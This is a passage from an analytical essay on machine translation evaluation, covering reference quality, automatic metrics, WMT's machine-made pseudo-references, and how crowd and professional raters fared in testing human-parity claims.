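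Replacing the reference with a correct translation into a third language switched 3 or 4 pairs under the learned metrics and at most one under chrF. Swapping names in the reference had the largest reported effect, switching 6 to 8 pairs under chrF, but this result is doubtful. After the swap, the chrF scores of the unchanged translations rose by an average of 43 points out of 100, and by 49 points in the passages with the fewest swapped names, the largest rise. Swapping names can't bring a reference that much closer to a translation, and fewer swaps should have a smaller effect. The altered references probably differed from the originals in some other way, perhaps because they came from a text closer to the translations under test.

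The study also looked at natural errors. WMT had two English–German references in 2024, so Kim and colleagues could score the first against the second, using 288 passages where the first had no marked errors. The first reference averaged 59.9 on chrF where the second was also clean and 52.2 where the second contained errors. But CometKiwi, which doesn't use the second reference, also gave lower scores on the passages where the second contained errors, so those passages were probably just harder.

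The paper also reports that chrF's correlation with MQM scores went from 0.14 in the clean group to −0.16 in the flawed one. This looks like the reversal that the simple model predicts, but it is unclear what the two figures measure. Translations without marked errors should all have the same MQM score, and a correlation requires scores that vary.

Earlier WMT results conflict. As Kanojia and colleagues summarize them, the 2020 metrics task found that reference quality made very little difference to the metrics' agreement with human scores, but the 2023 task, which included the poor Chinese–English reference, found that low-quality references can dramatically harm it.

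The 2025 evaluation task covered more languages. Lavie and colleagues compared the five pairs in which the reference alone took first place with three in which it ranked low (English–Russian, English–Chinese and Czech–German). Soft pairwise accuracy was about 0.15 to 0.16 lower in the second group for BLEU, chrF and YiSi-1, but only 0.04 lower for COMET-22.

Range restriction explains part of this. Human scores ranged from 70.5 to 88.4 for the evaluated English–Chinese translations, compared with 10.5 to 87.5 for English–Icelandic. COMET-22 was tested on the same narrow range with the same references, so its smaller loss suggests that string matching suffers more from a weak reference. COMET-22 may also have benefited from more training data for these languages. chrF averaged 0.79 over all 14 language pairs with references, and it would have to lose about twice as much as it did to reach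 0.5, the level of random guessing. A weak reference seems to have made chrF less able to distinguish between systems without reversing its ranking, at least across a full field of about 19 systems.

A reference can influence human raters in the same way. Kim and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Ma, Graham and colleagues, in which raters who saw low-quality references showed a stronger bias and agreed less with one another. People who rate a chatbot's answers usually have no written reference, but they still compare each answer with what they believe to be right. If the model carries over to them, they can recognise many answers as better than anything they could have written, because they don't share most of a weaker system's mistakes. They would favour the worse answer mainly on questions where they share the weaker system's misconception.

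### What metrics gain and lose without the reference

One remedy is to rely less on the reference, as many learned metrics do, or to drop it, as quality estimation does. But learned metrics are trained on human ratings, which can bring the reference back indirectly. MetricX-25's training ratings, for example, cover years when WMT's crowd raters compared translations into English with the reference. A metric trained on such scores can pick up the reference's faults even if it never uses a reference afterwards.

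Training a metric on thousands of ratings averages out careless slips, so the metric can become more consistent than any single rater. But averaging doesn't correct a mistake that most raters make in the same direction. And if raters give an adequate translation and an excellent one the same score, the metric can't learn the difference from their scores.

Dropping the reference also loses information. The table shows Lavie and colleagues' results for the 14 language pairs with references. The system-level figure is soft pairwise accuracy. The segment-level figure is the share of pairs of translations of the same passage that the scorer and the rater ranked in the same order, adjusted for ties. TASER is a set of grading instructions for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model.

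| Scorer | Uses the reference | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| TASER | yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER | no | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| MetricX-25 | yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25 | no | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| CometKiwi | no | 0.526 | 0.484 |

The two scorers tested both with and without the reference did better with it, on single passages and on whole systems. On single passages, the top three were YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, which, like YiSi-1, measures similarity in meaning. None of the three is trained on human quality scores. On whole systems, GPT-4.1 ranked first, scoring without a reference.

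The success of the older metrics surprised the organisers, who suggest harder source texts, longer passages and a wider range of languages and quality as possible reasons. Some systems had also been trained using learned metrics, which made those metrics less reliable. A reference therefore still helps to rank systems that vary widely in quality. These averages don't show whether it helps to rank the best few systems, and they include several languages in which the human translator still outperformed the systems.

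### Machine-made references in 2026

Human references are expensive, and in 2026 WMT replaced many of them. WMT (2026) announced that the references for its evaluation task would be machine translations that people had post-edited or that a program had generated and selected, and that Czech–Ukrainian would have no references. The test data label each reference by its origin, and metrics did not have to use the references (WMT, 2026).

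Kanojia and colleagues built the automatic references, which they call pseudo-references, for 16 language pairs. Ten of the pairs had no human reference. Seven models translated 3,277 documents using up to five prompts, producing about 80,000 candidates. Three learned metrics (MetricX-24, CometKiwi-XL and xCOMET-XL) scored the candidates without a reference, and a program picked one candidate for each document.

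The first version of this program picked some text in the wrong language. A language identifier flagged 154 of the 3,277 winners, nine of them wrongly because it confused Indonesian with Malay. Of the 198 winners for Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. For one piece of old film dialogue, MetricX-24 predicted an error score of 1.65 for a fluent Russian version and 2.58 for the Kazakh version that should have won. The other two metrics also ranked the Russian first, so reweighting the three would not have helped. Kanojia and colleagues solved the problem by subtracting a penalty that grew with the identifier's confidence that the language was wrong. GPT-5.5 then repaired 29 weak selections.

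To decide which metric should make the choice, they tested all three against human scores from 2025. For each of 1,409 paragraphs in seven language pairs, they took the translation that raters had scored highest and correlated its metric score with its human score. The correlation was 0.50 for MetricX-24, 0.17 for xCOMET-XL and 0.07 for CometKiwi-XL. The final program relied on MetricX-24 and used xCOMET-XL's error marks to break ties.

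These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because they pool language pairs whose human scores aren't comparable. Raters gave the best English–Chinese translations an average of 98.9, while different raters gave the best English–Icelandic translations an average of 83.4. A metric can get a high pooled correlation just by giving lower scores to the languages with lower human averages. MetricX-24 followed this pattern, and its averages for the seven languages correlate with the human averages at 0.82. The averages of CometKiwi-XL and xCOMET-XL correlate at about −0.35 and −0.44, which must have lowered their pooled correlations.

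The test also compared translations of different paragraphs, whereas the program had to choose between translations of the same document. On the more relevant question of which of two translations was better, MetricX-24 agreed with raters 58% of the time, CometKiwi-XL 57% and xCOMET-XL 56%, where guessing gives 50%.

WMT's raters later scored the pseudo-references as if they were another competing system. When the program had kept a translation by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, the pseudo-reference scored within about 2 points of the six strongest systems on the same passages. In about a third of the passages, the program had kept a translation by a smaller open model, and the pseudo-reference scored 14 to 17 points behind those systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged between 82 and 83 on both sets of passages, so the second set wasn't harder. Quality estimation had repeatedly picked the weaker translation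 from a pool that also contained candidates from the two stronger models.

Human translation from scratch had the highest average, but it covered at most six language pairs, including three (English into Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese) in which the human reference had already won outright in 2025. Its first place therefore doesn't show that human translators have overtaken the systems in general.

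On the 1,363 passages that had both, the human translations averaged 83.7 and the pseudo-references 78.0. Kanojia and colleagues scored 30 systems with chrF against each set, and the pseudo-references still matched the human ranking just as well. Kendall's tau was 0.83 with the pseudo-references and 0.82 with the human translations, a difference of about two system pairs out of 435. Under the model, this can happen because mistakes in a reference that the systems don't share lower all their scores alike. But the comparison covers one metric and at most six language pairs. Over all 16 language pairs and 38 systems, tau was 0.63 with the pseudo-references, and there is no matching figure for human translations.

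A machine-made reference also favours the system that wrote it. GPT-5.5 wrote 23% of the pseudo-references and got the highest chrF score of any system against them, although human raters placed it eighth. It presumably matched its own wording and mistakes more often than other systems did. Kendall's tau barely changes with such an error, because moving one of 38 systems from eighth place to first reverses only seven of the 703 pairs. Scores against a reference can therefore rank the systems well overall and still put the wrong one first.

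## How crowd raters failed and professional translators replaced them

Many of the human scores that WMT used to test metrics came from crowd workers. Between 2018 and 2021, several research groups found that these scores no longer reliably separated strong systems from one another or from human translators. Professional translators could still see the differences, so their ratings exposed the failure, and they then replaced the crowd workers. This episode is the most complete record of a human standard saturating, from the first misleading results to the change of raters.

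### Microsoft's claim of human parity

The failure of crowd raters came to light through claims that machines now translated as well as people. In 2016, Google wrote that its system approached the quality of average bilingual translators on some test sets. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) went further and claimed that a Microsoft system had reached human parity. The paper defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores people gave to a machine's translations of a test set and the scores they gave to human translations of the same texts.

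Under this definition, failing to find a difference counts as parity. Noisy ratings or a small sample make parity easier to reach, and raters who can no longer tell good translations from better ones will find it in any strong system.

Otherwise the protocol followed the best practice of the time. Bilingual crowd workers saw a Chinese sentence with one English translation and rated how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning, from 0 to 100. They saw no reference translation, so they couldn't favour translations that resembled one. The team mixed in deliberately damaged translations to catch workers who weren't paying attention. It ran six campaigns with 15 raters each, three on the same set of sentences and three on new sets.

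Over the first three campaigns, the strongest version of the system averaged 69.0, and a professional translation that Microsoft had commissioned averaged 68.5. The two were statistically tied in each of the six campaigns. The official WMT reference, an older human translation, averaged 62.1, and the online services of Microsoft and Google averaged 56.0 and 54.1.

These scores looked plausible, with the online services last every time and the best system and the commissioned translation always in the top group. But the safeguards tested whether raters were attentive and consistent, and attentive, consistent raters can still miss subtle errors. Nearly the same people took part in the first three campaigns, so repeating the test would repeat their oversights. The human translation got a higher standardised score than the system in five of the six campaigns, including all three with new sentences,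 but each result counted as parity because no margin was significant on its own.

### Test material, context and skill

Microsoft released its translations and ratings, and other groups used them to check the claim. One problem was that about half of the 2,001 Chinese test sentences had been translated from English news for WMT, so the system was translating them back. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, which makes the machine's task easier. In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), Toral, Castilho and colleagues had five people rank the human translation, Microsoft's and Google's. The human translation ranked significantly higher than Microsoft's on sentences originally written in Chinese, while Microsoft's ranked slightly higher, though not significantly, on those that came from English.

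Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, found the same split in the crowd scores behind Microsoft's headline result.

| Original language | Distinct sentences | Human translation | Microsoft's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 92 | 67.1 | 64.3 |
| English | 89 | 70.0 | 73.8 |
| Both | 181 | 68.5 | 69.0 |

The tie was an average of two opposite results. It was also based on only 181 distinct sentences, with nine scores for each translation. Repeated scores don't show how the human and the machine would compare on other sentences. Graham and colleagues calculated that a test needs about 385 distinct items to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap roughly the size of the one in Microsoft's data.

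A weak human translation can also produce a tie. For *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), Läubli, Castilho and colleagues ordered a second professional translation that was heavily edited for fluency. Professional translators compared it with the output of Microsoft's system over whole documents. They preferred the human version by 61% to 18% for fluency, but only by 50% to 41% for meaning, a difference that was not significant. The editing had apparently removed content. In a blind check of 150 sentences, 62 of the edited translations lacked part of the meaning, compared with 34 of the machine's and 22 of those Microsoft had commissioned.

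Missing context was a separate problem, and it affected professionals as well. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) asked translators with an average of 13.7 years' experience to compare the human and machine translations side by side and pick the better one. The translators sometimes judged single sentences in random order and sometimes whole news articles. Those judging meaning also saw the Chinese source, while those judging fluency saw only the English. All the texts were originally written in Chinese.

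| | Preferred human | Tie | Preferred machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 41% | 9% | 50% |
| Meaning, whole documents | 52% | 11% | 37% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 51% | 17% | 32% |
| Fluency, whole documents | 50% | 29% | 22% |

When the professionals judged meaning in single sentences, they, like Microsoft's crowd, found no significant difference between the human and machine translations. When they judged whole documents, they significantly preferred the human translation. If all the judgments were independent, chance would produce a shift this large about once in 75 experiments. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that, because the sentence judgments come from two translators and the document judgments from four.

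One article was about an app that the human translator consistently called "WeChat Move the Car". Within six sentences, the machine translated the name as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees only one of these sentences has little reason to suspect the name, but a reader of the whole article can see that the names conflict.

The study by Toral and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of raters' skill, because all the raters saw the same display, including the neighbouring source sentences. Two of the five raters were professional translators, and the other three were bilingual language-technology researchers, much like some of WMT's own raters. In a statistical model of the rankings for texts originally written in Chinese, the human translation led Microsoft's system by 1.05 points among the professionals. Among the researchers it led by 0.38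 points, which was not significant even though they had supplied more judgments. The researchers leaned the same way as the professionals but distinguished less clearly between the two translations.

The researchers also agreed with one another less than the professionals did. On the documents that all five people had rated, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.13 among the researchers and 0.25 between the professionals. Over the full set of documents, the scores were closer, at 0.20 and 0.27. With so few people, one unusual rater could account for much of the difference.

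Läubli and colleagues drew five recommendations from these experiments in 2020. They advised evaluators to hire professional translators as raters, have them judge whole documents, and ask about fluency as well as meaning. They also advised using only texts originally written in the source language and avoiding human translations heavily edited for fluency. The evidence covers one language pair and one kind of text, with only a few raters for each recommendation.

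### Later claims of parity

At WMT 2018, an English–Czech system outscored the human reference, although the organisers warned against concluding that it had matched human translators. The following year, WMT used only texts originally written in the source language and showed raters the sentences of each document in order. Läubli and colleagues point out that the human translation then scored significantly higher than the same system.

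The new protocol still produced three claims of human parity or super-human performance, all for a system built by Facebook. Toral (2020) re-tested them in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*. Fourteen people judged about 300 sentences per language pair, with the source and the surrounding text available. The non-translators among them were native speakers of the target language with an advanced command of the source language. The table shows how often translators and non-translators preferred the human or the machine translation, excluding ties. For German–English, it lists the two translators separately.

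| Language pair | Claim at WMT 2019 | Translators (human / machine) | Non-translators (human / machine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | Machine better | 37% / 35% | 37% / 42% |
| English–Russian | Parity | 42% / 34% | 46% / 36% |
| German–English | Parity | 46% / 34% and 57% / 35% | 19% / 66% |

Only English–German remained a tie. In English–Russian, translators and non-translators reached the same verdict, so professional training wasn't always necessary. In German–English, both translators preferred the human translation, while the only non-translator preferred the machine translation by more than three to one, so the reversal comes from one person's ratings.

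WMT's German–English raters had also compared each translation with a reference. The machine's output was much closer to that reference (35.9 BLEU) than the human translation under test was (21.9 BLEU), which may have lowered the human translation's ratings. The two translators found no significant difference between the machine's output and the reference itself.

Some claims for machine translation held up better. In *Transforming machine translation*, Popel, Tomkova and colleagues tested their English–Czech system, CUBBITT, in a blind evaluation with context. It preserved meaning significantly better than a professional agency did, although the judges found the human translations more fluent. Raters who favor the machine therefore haven't necessarily failed.

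### Professionals re-score WMT 2020

These re-examinations each compared only two or three translations of a text. Freitag and colleagues tested whether WMT's raters could rank more in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. They took ten sets of translations for each of two language pairs from WMT 2020, including the leading systems and two or three human versions. For each pair, six professional translators marked errors under MQM, three to each passage. Six other professionals scored the same translations on a simple scale from 0 to 6. Crowd workers also used that scale and could see the source and the whole document.

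The table compares each ranking with the one from MQM. The agreement counts follow from the published ranks.

| Raters and method | English–German pairs in the same order | Ranks of the human versions | Chinese–English pairs in the same order | Ranks of the human versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT, 0 to 100 | 29 of 45 | 1, 4, 10 | 18 of 36 | 9 |
| Crowd, 0 to 6 | 41 of 45 | 1, 2, 5 | 27 of 45 | 2, 7 |
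| Professionals, 0 to 6 | 44 of 45 | 1, 2, 3 | 44 of 45 | 1, 2 |
| Professionals, MQM | – | 1, 2, 3 | – | 1, 2 |

WMT scored only nine of the Chinese–English translations, presumably because the tenth served as the reference.

Under MQM, every human translation scored better than every machine translation. In English–German, the two ordinary human translations averaged 0.75 and 0.91 error points per passage, compared with 2.02 for the best system. In Chinese–English, the figures were 3.43 and 3.62, compared with 5.03. The third English–German human version was a paraphrase of an existing reference, which linguists had reworded as much as possible. WMT's raters had ranked it last of ten, but the professionals ranked it third, with 1.41 error points. This suggests that WMT's raters had penalised free phrasing much as BLEU does.

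The order of the machines changed as well. A Chinese–English system from DiDi fell from second place to second-last. WMT's ranking of the eight Chinese–English machines agreed with the professionals' on 18 of 28 pairs, which is hard to distinguish from chance. WMT's ranking also reversed the professionals' order between the human translation and each of the eight machines. WMT's raters scored against a reference, which may have contributed to the reversal.

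Most automatic metrics agreed with the professionals' ranking of the machines more closely than WMT's human raters did. Kendall's tau between the metrics and MQM averaged 0.64 for English–German and 0.44 for Chinese–English. The corresponding values for WMT's human scores, calculated from the published ranks, are about 0.33 and 0.29. These figures are imprecise because they cover only seven machines for English–German and eight for Chinese–English, and the metrics' average for Chinese–English was not statistically significant.

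The metrics could not have exposed the whole failure, though, and better judges were needed to show it. When Freitag and colleagues included the human translations, the metrics' average tau with MQM fell to 0.12 and 0.16, while their tau with WMT's scores was 0.39 and 0.43. The metrics tended to match WMT's raters, who were wrong about whether humans or machines translated better, so checking those raters against the metrics would have been reassuring.

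There are good reasons to trust the professionals. Two separate groups, using different methods, produced almost the same ranking without being told which translations were human. Loyalty to their profession probably doesn't explain the ranking, since raters using MQM placed several machines above the human references in 2024. Each MQM score is also based on marked errors that another translator can check.

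WMT's metrics task later used MQM scores from professionals as its standard. Reliable rankings still required many ratings. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a ranking with an expected tau of 0.9 against their full results would need 951 ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English.

### Whether the protocol was at fault

Much of the early evidence supports one defence of crowd rating, that a bad protocol would have misled anyone. Professionals who judged the meaning of isolated sentences also missed the difference between human and machine translation. When Toral and colleagues analysed Microsoft's own crowd ratings for texts originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored significantly higher.

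Graham and colleagues then repeated the test with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, using only texts originally written in Chinese, with sentences in their proper order and about 900 distinct sentences per translation. The crowd gave the human translation 80.3 and Microsoft's system 76.5, a significant difference. So crowd workers could detect the difference with a better test design, although about half of the ratings came from workers who failed the quality checks.

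The English–German results from WMT 2020 also support this reply. The raters who put the paraphrase last were a mix of researchers and translators, not a pure crowd. Their ranking agreed with MQM on 29 pairs, while the ranking from actual crowd workers, who used the 0-to-6 scale, agreed on 41. WMT's ranking was noisier because it had collected fewer than one rating for every two passages and had covered different documents for different systems.

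Differences in protocol don't explain the Chinese–English results as easily. Crowd workers and professionals used the same scale and display, but the crowd's ranking matched MQM's on only 27 pairs, while the professionals' matched on 44. The crowd's averages were noisier because they came from one rating per passage instead of three. But more ratings of the same kind would not be expected to widen the gaps between those averages. The crowd's scores for all ten translations lay between 4.83 and 5.11, and five machines scored above one of the human translations. The professionals' scores ranged from 3.89 to 4.34, and both human translations scored at least 0.26 points above every machine.

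The crowd may have done so much better in English–German than in Chinese–English because more of the raters could read the source language. All the raters were native speakers of the target language, and many native German speakers read English well, while few native English speakers read Chinese. Carelessness among the 70 Chinese–English crowd workers could also explain the gap, and we can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

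The protocol therefore explains most of the 2018 parity result, but the raters' lack of skill or care more likely explains what went wrong in Chinese–English even with a better protocol. A company that relies on crowd votes to compare chatbots can improve its protocol by showing raters the full conversation and testing on a much larger set of realistic questions. But if the raters can't recognise the errors, the company has to find people who can, and they may be scarce for some of the work that AI systems now do.

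## How well professional raters separate today's best systems

Between 2018 and 2021, professional translators exposed the failure of crowd raters by seeing differences that the crowd missed. No obviously better group of judges exists to check the professionals, so if they failed too, it would be harder to notice. Professionals often disagree with one another about strong translations, and some programs now agree with a professional about as well as a second professional does. Both would happen if professionals had stopped seeing real differences between translations, but also if those differences had become small.

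### What agreement with a single rater can show

In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (2025), Proietti, Perrella and Navigli ranked human annotators alongside the metrics, using another human judgment as the standard. The best metrics often ranked level with or above the annotators, but the researchers urged caution about calling this parity.

A metric can track quality better than any single rater and still do worse than a small panel. Suppose all raters respond to the same quality, each with independent random errors, and each rater's scores correlate with quality at 0.6. Two raters then correlate with each other at 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. A metric that correlates with quality at 0.7 correlates with each rater at 0.42, so it predicts one rater's scores better than the other rater does. It also tracks quality better than either rater, but the average of three raters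 correlates with quality at 0.79.

Comparing a metric and an expert by their correlation with an ordinary rater can rank them in the wrong order if the rater misses errors that the expert sees. Suppose obvious errors account for half the variance in quality and subtle errors for the other half. The ordinary rater responds only to the obvious errors, and random noise adds an equal amount of variance to the rater's scores. A metric that detects only the obvious errors correlates with this rater at 0.71. An expert who detects every error correlates with the rater at only 0.50, because the rater's scores leave out half of what the expert sees. The metric therefore ranks above the expert, although it correlates with true quality at 0.71 and the expert at 1.

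A careless rater has a similar effect. If one of two rounds of human scores is worthless, the agreement between the rounds is zero. A program whose agreement is 0.4 with the good round and zero with the worthless one averages 0.2. That is higher than the human figure, even if the good raters are far better judges than the program.

Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, made this kind of comparison for 70 language pairs. A vendor recruited people to mark errors in translated web pages under MQM, in two rounds, and four language models received similar instructions. The annotators had to be fluent in the source language and native speakers of the target language, though for rare pairs the vendor hired linguists when it could not find professional graders. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1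 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for systematic disagreement. Researchers commonly want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions, and nearly all the language pairs scored below that.

In the 32 language pairs without English, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the annotators significantly better than they agreed with one another in 20 cases, and significantly worse in 2. In the 38 pairs with English, it did significantly better in 5 cases and significantly worse in 5. The model had an advantage in the pairs without English mainly because the annotators agreed with one another much less there. For English–Hindi and English–Thai, agreement between the two human rounds was about zero or below, and Gemini agreed much better with one round than with the other. Almaghout and colleagues suspect that one round is faulty in such cases and suggest using models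 to find faulty rounds. They also warn that where human ratings are unreliable, a model's higher agreement does not show that it can replace people.

People did better on WMT's ESA scores from 2025. In 20 of the 44 combinations of language pair and subject area, they agreed with one another significantly more than Gemini agreed with them, and in 8 they agreed significantly less. Stronger models than these four existed by late 2026, so the results are weak evidence about the best automatic graders.

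The figures for human raters don't depend on the choice of model, though. When two professionals marked errors in the same WMT 2023 translations, their overlap was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones, where 1 means they marked exactly the same errors. Strong systems make few major errors, so ranking them depends increasingly on minor errors, which raters agree on less.

High agreement can mislead too. For English–Egyptian Arabic, alpha between human raters was above 0.90 in every subject area. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian. The human raters followed the instruction to give those a zero, while the models gave many of them high scores. The human agreement mostly reflects this one gross error, so it doesn't show that the same people could rank good Egyptian translations. A single terrible system inflated BLEU's correlation in much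 the same way in 2019.

Tencent's test of its own grading program, TransRubric, shows how noisy a single professional's score can be. In *Hy-MT3*, ten professional annotators scored three translations of each of 217 Chinese and English texts from 0 to 100. The ten scores for one translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points, compared with 3.3 points for ten runs of TransRubric. The comparison favors the program because it sets differences between ten people against differences between repeated runs of one judge, which can make the same mistake every time.

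Tencent then measured how often each judge preferred the better of two translations. The annotators averaged 54.7%, only a little better than a coin toss. TransRubric reached 59.9%, and the three best annotators reached 60.1% to 61.3%. With 651 pairs, chance alone moves such a percentage by about 2 points, so TransRubric and the three best annotators were effectively tied. Translation experts had determined which translation was better by revising the annotators' own scores and averaging them, which should have favoured the annotators. Random errors in judging single pairs largely cancel when raters rank whole systems, but ranking whole systems doesn't correct for translation mistakes that nearly every rater overlooks.

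### Errors that WMT's raters did not mark

In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors by re-rating English–Russian translations from WMT 2024. They took 497 passages, averaging 35 words, each with the human reference translation and the output of the seven top-rated systems. Thirteen professional translators, chosen through tests and interviews, worked without time pressure under a new protocol called RATE. They labelled each error with a type and a severity from 1 to 5, then scored accuracy and fluency separately. A second, in-house group used ordinary ESA. Its members were native Russian speakers with advanced English, but they did not need a degree or experience in translation.

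| | WMT's raters (ESA) | In-house raters (ESA) | Expert translators (RATE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per translated passage | 34 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Errors marked per passage | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Major errors | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Minor errors | 0.43 | 1.66 | 2.59 |
| Gap between first and seventh place, in points | 4.9 | 8.0 | 9.6 |

The major and minor errors in the last column exclude the lowest of RATE's five severities. WMT's raters covered only 21% of the errors that the experts marked, while the experts covered 90% of the errors that WMT's raters marked. The 90% is inflated because a passage in which WMT's raters marked nothing counts as fully covered. If half of the passages had no marks from WMT's raters, the experts covered about 80% of the marks in the rest. If 70% had none, the experts covered about two thirds. The experts also marked an error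 every seven or eight words on average, so some of their marks would overlap with anyone's by chance. The 21% is more reliable, since few passages can have been free of expert marks.

WMT's raters separated the eight translations less clearly than the experts did, but put them in nearly the same order. Their average scores agree with the experts' on which translation is better in 25 of the 28 pairs. In the 2024 test of ESA on German, one group of MQM raters likewise marked about a sixth as many errors as another but picked the same winner in almost every pair. Raters who miss most errors can still rank systems correctly if the errors they miss are distributed among the systems much like the ones they notice.

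On these passages, WMT's raters had placed seven of the eight translations in a single statistical tie. The experts separated the translations more clearly, and the gap between first and seventh place was about twice as wide in their scores. Popov and colleagues report that the experts' scores formed seven distinct groups, but this probably overstates their precision. Seven groups among eight translations allow only one tie, so at least one of two neighbouring pairs, separated by 0.07 and 0.22 points, must count as significantly different. About 500 passages could hardly establish such a small difference in averages. The significance test may have found one because it compares ranks rather than averages, but the wider gaps are better evidence than the number of groups that the experts could tell the translations apart.

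Part of the apparent tie at the top came from combining accuracy and fluency in one score. The experts' combined score was 83.9 for both the human translation and the best system, Dubformer. Dubformer led by 2.8 points on accuracy, and the human translation led by 3.0 on fluency. The raters saw both differences clearly, but averaging cancelled them out. ESA's single score can hide such a trade-off even when the rater has noticed it.

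### Errors or preferences

An expert who marks seven times as many errors as another rater may be catching errors the other missed or applying a stricter standard. The experts gave the human reference an average of 9.4 error points per passage, nearly the equivalent of two major errors in 35 words, whereas the WMT raters' marks averaged 1.0. Either the professional translation was seriously flawed throughout, or the experts applied a standard that most professional work would fail.

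Fluency problems such as awkward phrasing accounted for about 42% of the experts' marks, and they are harder to verify than a wrong number or a missing clause. RATE's guidelines include examples of a clear error and a more debatable one. One translation renders "We've all been there" as a statement about a physical place, which any bilingual reader would reject. Another translates "digital rights management" word for word, although Russian has a better-known term, and some translators might accept the literal version.

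Other evidence suggests that many of the extra marks were real errors. Only about 7% had the lowest severity, which the guidelines reserve for points that some translators would not call mistakes. The in-house raters, working separately with a simpler protocol, marked almost as many major errors as the experts. But they covered only 52% of the experts' marks overall, and two in-house raters overlapped on 59%, so a large minority of marks had no support from a second person.

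Popov and colleagues acknowledge that they had no objective measure of annotation quality. A stronger test would have had other translators accept or reject each mark without knowing which system produced the text. Without such a test, the 21% shows that WMT's raters left much unmarked, but not that they missed four out of five genuine errors. Whether the unmarked problems are errors or preferences matters less for ranking than it seems, because a translation that violates a preference most readers share is worse for them. A preference held by only one person adds noise to the ranking.

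### Choosing harder texts

No rater can separate systems on a text that every system translates perfectly. In *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty*, Proietti, Perrella and colleagues (2025) found that the 2024 WMT test set was too easy. The best system in each language almost always scored between 90 and 100, and the leading English–Spanish systems made so few errors that careful raters could not have found large differences between them.

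Difficulty sampling selects the source texts that systems are likely to translate badly. A text's difficulty for a given system and target language is the score that human raters give the translation, with a lower score meaning a harder text. The best estimator, Sentinel-src, is a neural network trained on past human ratings to predict this score from the source text alone. Proietti and colleagues tested it by comparing its ranking of the texts with the ranking by each system's human scores. Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, averaged 0.18, against 0.12 for text length and at most 0.10 for the two language models they prompted. All of these are low, but even perfect knowledge of each text's average difficulty would only have reached 0.22, because which texts are hard varies by system and language.

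Kocmi and colleagues used the method for the news, speech and social media texts at WMT in 2025. They averaged the predictions for each document's paragraphs, kept the documents predicted to be hardest and removed garbled ones by hand. They had too little literary material to choose from, and the literary texts turned out to be the easiest. Speech was the hardest, though errors in the automatic transcripts probably contributed.

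A difficult text does not necessarily separate systems, since they may all fail on it equally. Proietti and colleagues showed that their text selection lowered average scores and left fewer perfect translations, which is necessary for better separation but not sufficient. They did not test whether raters then ranked the systems more reliably. Texts that Sentinel-src scored as hard tended to produce more distinct translations, with a correlation of 0.36, but two other measures of how much the translations differed were almost unrelated to its scores.

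The method also probably favors human translators over machines. In the 2024 data, text difficulty correlated more strongly between different systems (tau of 0.15 to 0.22) than between systems and human translators (0.11 to 0.14). Texts chosen because they are hard for machines are therefore likely to be somewhat easier for people, which may have helped the human references that reached the top group in 2025.

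### Showing several translations at once

Contrastive ESA addresses the noise in the ratings. Zouhar and colleagues first tested its revised instructions, tutorial and scale by showing professional raters one translation at a time. Two raters' scores for the same translation differed by 13.4 points on average, compared with 15.9 for the same kind of raters under ordinary ESA. Raters also marked more errors per passage (3.5 instead of 2.8) and took about 10% longer.

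A larger test varied the number of translations shown on the screen at once. Professional translators rated ten Japanese translations of each of 97 English passages from WMT 2025. One of the ten was by a human.

| Translations on screen | Seconds per passage | Difference between raters | Errors marked per passage | Human translation | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 20.0 | 1.9 | 75.5 | 80.4 |
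| 2 | 55 | 19.0 | 1.3 | 81.2 | 85.4 |
| 3 | 54 | 17.0 | 1.5 | 81.3 | 83.2 |
| 4 | 59 | 19.0 | 1.6 | 81.1 | 82.5 |

Showing raters three translations at once gave the best combination of speed and agreement. Raters read the source only once for all three, so organisers could collect about 45% more ratings at the same cost, which would reduce the random error of a system's average by about 17%. Comparing translations made raters more consistent, but they marked fewer errors per passage than when they saw one translation at a time. The ranking of systems was only slightly more stable. Rankings from part of the data matched the full ranking with a tau of 0.81 for three translations on the screen and 0.80 for one.

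Raters still could not separate the leading systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in three of the four formats and a system called Algharb in the other, never by more than 0.8 points. The format did affect the human translation's rank. It placed fifth when raters saw one translation at a time, joint fourth when they saw two, and third when they saw three or four. Its distance from Gemini shrank from 4.9 points to 1.4. With only 97 passages, this could be chance, or raters may appreciate a human translator's choices more when they can see the alternatives.

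None of these placings matches WMT's official 2025 result for English–Japanese, which put the human reference alone in first place. The contrastive test left out the literary texts and used different raters, and either change could explain the difference. Professionals easily separate good systems from weak ones, but whether they rank the human or the best machine first depends on the raters and the texts.

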